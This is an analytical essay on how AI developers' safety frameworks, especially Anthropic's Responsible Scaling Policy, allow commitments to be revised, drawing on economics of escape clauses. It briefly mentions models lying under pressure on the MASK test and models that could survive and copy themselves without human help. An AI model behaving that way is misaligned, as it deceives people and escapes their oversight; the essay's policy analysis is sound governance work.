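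The later self counts the future at a fraction β of its true value, so when her real need to spend is θ, she behaves like an untempted person whose need is θ/β. Suppose real needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. Someone with a need of 1.2 then acts as though it were 1.5, the greatest possible need. Someone whose need is above 1.2 wants to spend more than any real need could justify, so letting her choose does no good.

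The remedy is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave people free to save any amount above it. The minimum should start to bind at the level of need that, when divided by β, equals the average need of everyone at or above that level. In this example that level is 1.0, so the minimum binds in half of all cases. It would bind in about a quarter of cases if the temptation were weaker (β = 0.9), and in six out of seven if it were stronger (β = 0.6).

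Amador and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when people undervalue something that benefits others, as companies may undervalue public safety. The result suggests setting a minimum standard that a company cannot revise and letting it choose its methods above that. It also suggests raising the minimum as the temptation grows, which is the opposite of what a company does when it lowers its standards because competition has become fiercer.

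A minimum safety standard has to be high enough to be useful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a model in which one developer builds a general system and another adapts it. In the model, some minimum standards leave both developers better off and make the product safer, because each can rely on the other's investment. But a weak standard applied to the second developer can lead the first to cut spending on safety so much that the product is less safe than it would be without regulation.

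A rule can penalize going below the minimum instead of forbidding it. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the earlier results and showed that the best contract may include a penalty that simply destroys value. Early withdrawal charges on savings accounts, which they discussed in a 2012 working paper, are an example. The charges discourage people from taking money out on a whim but still let them withdraw it in an emergency.

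Susanne Lohmann applied a similar idea to central banks in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It can dismiss him, but doing so would hurt the government. In ordinary times he keeps inflation low. When a shock is so extreme that the government would consider dismissing him anyway, he gives way, so the policy is flexible when flexibility is most valuable.

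Suppose the AI company would do 40 of expected harm to outsiders by releasing without the safeguard, and must pay a fee of 40 to break its promise. It would wait if the delay cost it 30 and release if the delay cost it 60. An unbreakable promise would force it to wait in both cases, even though in the second, waiting would cost more than the harm it prevented. The fee should probably be higher than 40, because some of the revenue the company loses by waiting goes to its rivals and is no loss to society. If the possible harm were 1,000, no plausible cost of delay would justify release. An unbreakable promise would then work just as well as a fee, without the risk of setting the fee too low.

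Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, explains why such fees are difficult to get right. His example is a government that promises to hold its exchange rate fixed except in a crisis. The fee for using this escape clause has to fall on the people who decide to use it. A cut in ministers' salaries would work, for example, but a fee that fell on the whole country would not be enough to make ministers follow the best rule.

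A penalty for breaking a promise may fail even when it is set correctly, because people's expectations can make the promise harder to keep. If workers expect the government to devalue the currency, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and gives the government a stronger reason to devalue. Obstfeld found that the result can be much worse than under an exchange rate that can never change. The AI company could have the same problem with its investors. If waiting costs 30, a fee of 40 is enough to make the company wait, but not if investors' expectation of a prompt launch has raised the cost of waiting to 45.

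An escape clause can depend on an audit instead of a fee. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) consider an organisation whose managers know more than headquarters but want to spend too much. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets managers spend freely up to a limit and request an audit when the limit seriously constrains them. If the audit supports their case, headquarters allows the extra spending. Headquarters need not audit everyone, and managers with weaker cases cannot get around the limit by exaggerating. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to show an outsider its evidence for an exception before falling below the minimum standard.

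The wording of the clause matters too. Halac and Yared describe how Germany once allowed exceptions to its budget rule for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could cover many situations. Since 2010 the clause has referred to natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve any use of the clause, along with a plan to pay down the excess borrowing. Gbohoui and Medas, writing for the International Monetary Fund during the COVID-19 pandemic, argued that governments needed a clear and transparent process for suspending their fiscal rules, so that flexibility did not become excessive discretion. An AI company could similarly specify which events would release it from a promise, who must agree that they have happened, and how it will return to the old standard.

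Halac and Yared assume that an audit reveals the truth perfectly. Auditors of AI models cannot yet count on that, since they can learn little from a good score on today's biology tests. An auditor could therefore be unable to tell whether a company's case for release is honest.

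## What the written frameworks allow companies to change

Germany's budget rule states which emergencies suspend it and who has to agree that one has happened. Readers can look for the same kind of terms in AI companies' safety frameworks, although these are not laws and few people could sue over them. The frameworks' wording determines when outsiders can fairly accuse a company of breaking its word.

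The terms vary considerably among four of the largest developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. xAI's current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

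OpenAI's terms may already have changed. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting them after Astra, a then-unreleased model, came close to the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said then that the older framework was still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

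### Who may change the text

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. It doesn't promise to announce changes in advance or to explain them, although the April 2025 version came with a twelve-item change log.

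OpenAI accepted stricter terms in the document it wrote for regulators. The company must show important changes to a committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish its reasons within 30 days of the update. It could therefore release a model under new terms before anyone outside had seen the reasons for them.

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, must confirm each new version of the framework, and the company must publish it with a justification. Google DeepMind leaves the review of changes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Its version history lists the changes, mostly without reasons. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges that version an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and the company's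 accountability to outsiders limited.

xAI has no amendment procedure at all. It promises a periodic review and expects "significant changes" as its models become more capable.

None of these four companies promises any notice, so each could publish a weaker framework and release a model under it on the same day.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

For each of its automated tests, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it hasn't if the scores stayed below the preset ones, or order deeper research such as laboratory studies. The group also weighs how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

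The group only advises. The chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. OpenAI notes that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

At Meta, the two officers who confirm changes to the framework also assign each model its risk level. One passage of the framework lets either officer approve a release, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, which could matter if the two officers disagreed. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unnamed "governance function". xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular risks but doesn't say who makes the final decision.

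At OpenAI and Meta, the chief executive or the Chief AI Officer can therefore allow the release of a model that has reached a threshold, either by judging that its risks are under control or by approving a new version of the rules. The same person holds both powers.

### What the company must then do

At OpenAI's "High" level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm by the time a model is released. At its "Critical" level, they must also do so during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

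In April 2025 OpenAI had not written that Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where the company had never placed a model before.

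The 2025 text led people to expect a rewrite at about this point, so OpenAI did not break a promise by rewriting it. But nobody in 2025 could have known which protections OpenAI was promising for a model like Astra, because the company had promised to stop and write a rule but left the choice of rule for later.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" a little before each dangerous level. When a model reaches one, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve more safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. This could be sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

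Once a model reaches a dangerous level for misuse, Google DeepMind may release it only after finding the remaining risk acceptable. It must support this finding with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. It can keep developing the model or use it internally without meeting this condition, but it must still judge its security against theft adequate.

Meta's duties have changed the most visibly. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the measure for a model at the critical risk level was "Stop", and for one at the high level "Do not release". In April 2026, about two months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's blog post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous".

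Meta's old thresholds applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as an essential controlling factor in it. The main test now is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, and many more models could do that. Meta also added the risk of losing control of a model. And if a model does well on simple hacking tests, Meta must treat it as high-risk and hold back that release until harder tests are complete. A model now crosses the thresholds more easily, but crossing them has weaker consequences.

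In the new version, Meta must protect a model at the critical level from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The requirement for the high level doesn't include the words "commercially practicable". Meta has thus allowed for cost at the level where theft would be most dangerous.

### "Will", "intend to" and "recommend"

Much depends on a single verb in Google DeepMind's clause on cyberattacks. The clause concerns models that could give attackers enough help to cause severe harm, and a standard called security level 2+, which should keep out well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees.

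If the company wrote that it *will* apply level 2+ to such models, applying anything less would break a promise. If it wrote that it *intends to*, it would only be reporting a plan. That statement would be false if the company had no such plan, but the company could change its mind the following year without breaking a promise.

Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ security as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". This is advice to the whole field, not a commitment by the company. Another section requires the company's own models to have either the recommended level of security or a level that the company otherwise assesses as adequate, so a model with weaker security than recommended can still comply. Google DeepMind adds that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, which is quite possibly true, but it doesn't commit to this.

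The word "will" does little to bind a company if the condition attached to it is vague. Under its June 2026 framework, xAI *will* proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but the framework gives no measure of acceptable risk.

Six months earlier, xAI (2025) had set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it could lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was not demanding, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have met it. But outsiders could run MASK themselves and find out if xAI broke the limit.

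A new model that answered 1 in 10 of the restricted questions would have failed under the December text. xAI would have had to fix the model, break its promise, or rely on a passage that allowed releases whose benefits outweighed the risk a test had identified. Under the June text, xAI can call the same risk acceptable and release the model unchanged, without violating or amending the framework.

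The June text mentions "risk tiers" that xAI reviews before accepting a risk, but does not describe them. The sentence is identical to one OpenAI published a month earlier in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where several pages of tiers follow it.

Meta still publishes some numerical targets. Before releasing a model above its moderate risk level, Meta wants safe responses to at least 80 per cent of the questions on a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40 per cent when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. It presents the figures as an illustration and may raise them. They are not very strict, since a model could give unsafe responses to more than half the questions when testers use these tricks and still pass, but publishing them lets readers see this and object.

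### When a rival is less careful

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added an escape clause that applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a model could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported.

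If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

This is a fairly good escape clause. It names an event that outsiders can look for, and it depends on the harm that OpenAI's safeguards can still prevent. OpenAI can't invoke it merely because a competitor is taking its customers.

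It still has weaknesses. OpenAI itself confirms the event and judges the risk. Staying more protective than the rival may also require very little. If the rival's filters stop 20 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 95 per cent to stopping 30 per cent and still be more protective. The only remaining check would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, and it is too easy to judge that risk acceptable. Once one poorly protected model is on the market, each further company can say with some truth that its own model adds only a little risk, even though the combined risk may be large.

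The clause also covers a rival that has built a dangerous model but not released it, even though the public can't yet misuse that model. It doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

OpenAI can also reach a similar result less publicly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public when this affects the outcome.

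Google DeepMind has no separate clause of this kind, but it can take rivals' conduct into account in its ordinary decisions. When it judges whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, in which case it thinks its own release probably adds little risk. It may also count its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models. OpenAI has to keep its protections stronger than a careless rival's, but Google DeepMind may match them and doesn't have to announce that it has done so.

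Google DeepMind defends this by arguing that some protections do society little good unless every developer adopts them. The argument is reasonable for protections against theft, because thieves who can steal an equally dangerous model from another developer gain little from stealing a second one. But every company can make the same argument while it waits for the others to act.

Meta's framework has no express clause about rivals, and its revision made the framework's coverage less dependent on them. The first version covered only models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence, so a dangerous model that only matched a competitor's could have fallen outside it. The revised framework also covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. For hacking, Meta compares the danger with a world that has no frontier AI, so a competitor's release doesn't make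 Meta's model look safer. But some of its other tests compare people using the new model with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so the new model will seem to add less danger as existing models improve.

xAI has no clause about rivals either, and hardly needs one, since it can take anything it likes into account when deciding what is acceptable.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
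|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves changes** | Chief executive or delegate, after advice | Unnamed bodies review them | Two named officers | Not stated |
| **Advance notice** | None promised | None promised | None promised | None promised |
| **Published reasons** | Only under its separate legal framework | Not promised | Promised | Not promised |
| **Who judges the threshold** | Advisory group, then chief executive | Unnamed "governance function" | The same two officers | Not stated |
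| **Who may override** | Chief executive; board | Not stated | Not stated; board has general oversight | Not stated |
| **Duty at the highest level** | Halt development until it has specified safeguards | Release only if remaining risk is acceptable | Develop only if risk is within acceptable levels | Proceed only if risk is acceptable |
| **Effect of a careless rival** | May lower safeguards, on conditions | Can make risk or security acceptable | No express clause | No express clause |

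### Why companies keep the right to revise

The companies all give roughly the same reason for keeping their frameworks open to change: the science is young. When OpenAI announced its 2025 revision, it called the framework a "living document" that it would update as it learned more. Google DeepMind says its framework is based on early research, and Meta calls testing AI models a nascent science.

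Some of the revisions support this. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning its tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards in place. It abandoned this method as flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger security than before for several kinds of model and adds a lower set of thresholds to catch less severe risks.

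An obvious objection is that a promise a company can rewrite at will doesn't bind it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 revision, praises the new structure but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Its complaint is that OpenAI mostly doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, not that OpenAI can amend the framework. Such vagueness gives a company much the same freedom as a right to revise, without the need to revise anything.

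A vague limit may be worse than a precise one that is later removed. When xAI deleted its numerical limits, anyone could compare the two versions and see what was missing. If it had written "acceptable" from the start, there would have been no change to notice. All companies have a reason to be vague, because relaxing a precise published limit risks embarrassment. Critics who count revisions may therefore be hardest on the companies that promised something definite.

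The companies have a sound reason for keeping the right to revise their frameworks, but it justifies improving tests and safeguards more readily than weakening obligations. All four companies treat these two kinds of change alike. A framework could let researchers replace a test whenever they found a better one, but require several months' public notice before the company weakened what it must do once a model crosses a threshold.

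## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. Some revisions replaced a test or added a threshold, while others weakened its commitments. The largest, in February 2026, withdrew the promise to pause. Anthropic published every version and usually explained its changes, so outsiders can trace the promise from when the company made it to when keeping it might have become very expensive.

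### The promise and its escape clauses

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the standard for the models of 2023. ASL-3 required stronger filters and security, mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described these two levels in detail but intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell which safeguards much more capable models would need.

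Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. If the company became able to build such a model before it had those safeguards, it would have to pause, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI could help with the defence. The company said it would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

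Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much broader clause about competitors. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its model would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

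An emergency of the first kind might never happen, but a careless competitor was quite likely to appear, so the promise had weakened well before 2026. Anthropic was still committed to holding back a dangerous model unless it could point to a rival that had made holding back pointless.

### Smaller changes on the way to ASL-3

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it admitted that it had not fully complied with version 1.0. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy lists four shortfalls. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, so they might have underestimated that performance. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that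 a model was below the threshold by the required margin, which the policy set at a sixfold increase in scale.

These lapses probably put nobody in danger, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But it dealt with three of the four by changing the policy's text. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, dropped the sixfold margin and cleared up the ambiguity about the autonomy tests. For the fourth lapse, the missing techniques, the company mainly changed its practice, by starting to track such gaps. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because frequent deadlines made teams rush their tests when they could have been improving them. This is plausible, and Anthropic may well be right that the deadline it missed by three days was badly chosen.

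The same version added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, but it weakened another. A model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have automatically required stricter safeguards under version 1.0, but only more tests and faster preparation under version 2.0. Anthropic had decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3.

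In March 2025, version 2.1 again strengthened the policy in one respect and weakened it in another. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below. Anthropic was about to use ASL-3 for the first time, so under the old text it would soon have had to say how it would recognise a model that needed ASL-4. It explained the change by saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, which may be true. As a result, the higher levels remained undefined, much like OpenAI's unwritten standard for its Critical level.

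Version 2.2, released on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that a catastrophe of the relevant kind would require many people to have a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to bring this about. It added that few employees could steal the model. The argument seems incomplete, since one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everybody a model without safeguards.

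Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had relaxed the security standard just before it had to meet it. It could have made the same argument for the change in 2024, because the argument did not depend on anything it had discovered that spring.

### What the promise achieved

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, although it had not established this. An if-then commitment with a margin for error should work this way.

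The most important of these safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic had published its plans for them in October 2024. One classifier would reassess each answer as the model wrote it, and could stop it partway through. The plans also included slower, more thorough checks afterwards, limits on who could use the model with fewer restrictions, and a process for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

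Anthropic credits the policy with making its staff treat these protections as requirements for a launch. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies later built similar classifiers against biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and it might have built some of the safeguards without any promise. But Anthropic published the requirement before the safeguards existed and then met it, which is fairly good evidence that the promise had an effect.

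Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, so this episode doesn't show whether it would have kept its promise if the cost had been high. The protection also turned out to be weaker than the company had believed, which shows that a company can fall short of a safety promise without anyone deciding to break it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity analysis of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

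### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two differ little for abilities that models may already have. Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as good as ASL-3 against people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it expects to meet the industry standard for this risk.

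For models that could dramatically speed up research, the industry recommendation is much stricter than Anthropic's own plan. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The developer should also be able to restrain its own insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete records of its AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' goals systematically and improve its search for jailbreaks. These steps are worthwhile, but Anthropic could take all of them and still be unable to make the strong argument.

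In its announcement, the company gave three main reasons for the change. It had found thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not joining in as the company had hoped. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels.

To illustrate the last point, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". This is the highest of RAND's five security levels. Yet Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mostly call for something near the fourth level, even for models that transform research. The example therefore makes the abandoned requirements look harder to meet than the ones Anthropic now thinks the industry needs.

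### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers of the company's models, the protections in place, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models already are, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model able to transform research and its public version leaves out important information.

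The reports have already given critics specific claims to dispute. In the first, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The old promise produced less public argument of this kind, but it went beyond describing a risk and committed Anthropic to a response if the risk was too high.

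A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It promises to try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't reach it. So far it has met several. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule. The aim was to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. This was a real achievement, because Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching the goal when it set it. But none of the roadmap's goals requires Anthropic to hold back a model if it misses them.

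The duty to delay remains only in an appendix about competitors, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could transform research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

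Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to hold a model back unless a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead unless it is clearly in the lead or all its rivals are demonstrably careful. In the many cases where Anthropic doesn't know how close or how careful its rivals are, it previously had to wait but no longer does. This change probably matters more than anything the appendix still promises.

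### Later versions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| **2.0** | 15 October 2024 | Exception for careless competitors; evaluations every six months; new threshold for AI research |
| **2.1** | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
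| **2.2** | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| **3.0** | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment withdrawn; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
| **3.1** | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| **3.2** | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| **3.3** | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
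| **3.4** | 8 July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; duty to disclose redactions; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a sentence from April in which the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. This expresses an attitude rather than a commitment, and the company was already free to pause without its policy's permission.

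The change to the weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to classify. The policy previously focused on weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Now a weapon with comparable consequences is enough, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whereas before it only had to significantly help a team with expert support.

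Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in what models can do, not in how much work researchers get through. The standard is demanding. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to making models nine times larger, a year at double speed must be equivalent to making them 81 times larger (9 × 9).

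Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold further. Anthropic says the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress dwindled, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason is that the threshold should mark the start of an accelerating process in which AI improves AI. The company can also declare the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

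A week after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold of twice the normal rate of progress. METR considered this plausible for the models of 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that the company's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

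On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had published an assessment saying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold on its own. The two statements are compatible, but readers can't check the first because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential. Version 3.4 was still the latest version of the policy when Zinner wrote two days after the filing.

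Under the old policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research could have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic had never written most of these safeguards, so we can't know exactly what it would have had to do in November 2026. But less than nine months after withdrawing the promise to pause, Anthropic reached the kind of threshold where that promise would have mattered most.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

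Karnofsky defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He recalled that the people behind such policies had hoped the policies would become a minimum for regulation if political support for safety was strong, and the best available substitute if it was weak. They had also wanted wider agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause without regulation, he wrote, was "not a core goal".

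He argues against keeping the old promise, saying that the evidence about thresholds is ambiguous, that the prospect of a pause discourages companies from declaring that a threshold has been crossed, that pausing alone does little good, and that rigid rules can do harm.

The evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is either low or high. It supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Still, the promise worked in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution despite ambiguous evidence. Ambiguity becomes a reason to drop the promise only when precaution becomes much more burdensome.

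Karnofsky's point about incentives has since received some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier research threshold, and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. But it decided that the models hadn't crossed it. In November, when crossing a threshold could no longer lead to a pause, Anthropic declared one met based on expectations alone. This is only one case, and the models had improved a great deal in between.

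Version 3.0 argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is serious when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, but much weaker when the paused model would have been the most dangerous one in the world. That is presumably why Anthropic kept a duty to delay if it is clearly ahead. The competitor clause of version 2.0 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards when a careless rival had caught up, so to justify removing the promise altogether, Karnofsky needs to explain why that clause was not enough. The best reason is probably that Anthropic could rarely prove what safeguards a rival had, and would have had to pause while it tried to find out.

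The three-month deadline for evaluations is a fair example of a rigid rule causing harm, but that is a reason to correct the details of a policy rather than remove the duty to pause.

Some critics objected that Anthropic had led them to believe the policy was binding, and the written record gives them good grounds. In its notes on version 2.0, Anthropic wrote of maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document, and readers could see that it was able to amend the text. But people usually expect amendments to change how a company keeps a commitment without removing the commitment itself.

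Karnofsky's remark about core goals doesn't answer this objection. A builder who promises to repair leaks hopes there won't be any, but he has still promised. Likewise, Anthropic could have committed to pausing as a last resort even if it never wanted to pause. If people joined the company, praised it or regulated it more gently because they believed it would pause if necessary, then it benefited from a promise that it later withdrew.

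Williams and Freund called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet, and their mixed verdict on it seems right given the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and accepted that it might have to stop while others went ahead. It could have kept the words and defined ASL-4 safeguards that were easy to provide, which it says would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it withdrew the promise openly. Keeping the words would have looked better in the short run but been worse, because outsiders would have gone on relying on a standard that no longer protected them. Anthropic could, however, have given employees and governments some notice first.

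### Why the promise changed

A company may lower a standard because its incentives have changed, because it has learned something, or because of what its rivals have done. Anthropic cited what it had learned and what its rivals had done.

Anthropic had learned that thresholds are hard to measure, and it had tried to resolve the uncertainty before giving up on them. This explains why version 3.0 replaces fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement for a strong safety argument, but not why the company is free to go ahead when it can't make one. That freedom needs a different justification, because uncertainty about a danger is not normally a reason to take fewer precautions.

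Anthropic justified that part of the change by pointing to its rivals. But it did not name any competitor's model that had made its restraint pointless, and it wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So it changed its promise because of a forecast. The forecast was reasonable, since several companies were close together and governments showed little interest in slowing them. But much of this was foreseeable in 2023, and more so in October 2024, when the company renewed its commitment with an exception in case rivals were careless.

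The appendix gives some support to Anthropic's explanation, since the company promises to match its rivals if they all adopt strong protections. But that condition is hard to meet, and Anthropic decides whether it has been met.

Time inconsistency fits the overall record better than new information does. Anthropic kept the promise when the burden was reasonable. It relaxed the security standard eight days before the deadline for meeting it, and withdrew the pause commitment before reaching the levels where a pause was most likely. Since 2023, its rules on reporting and outside review have mostly become stricter, while its duties to hold back a model have mostly become weaker, despite a few added thresholds. New information alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern.

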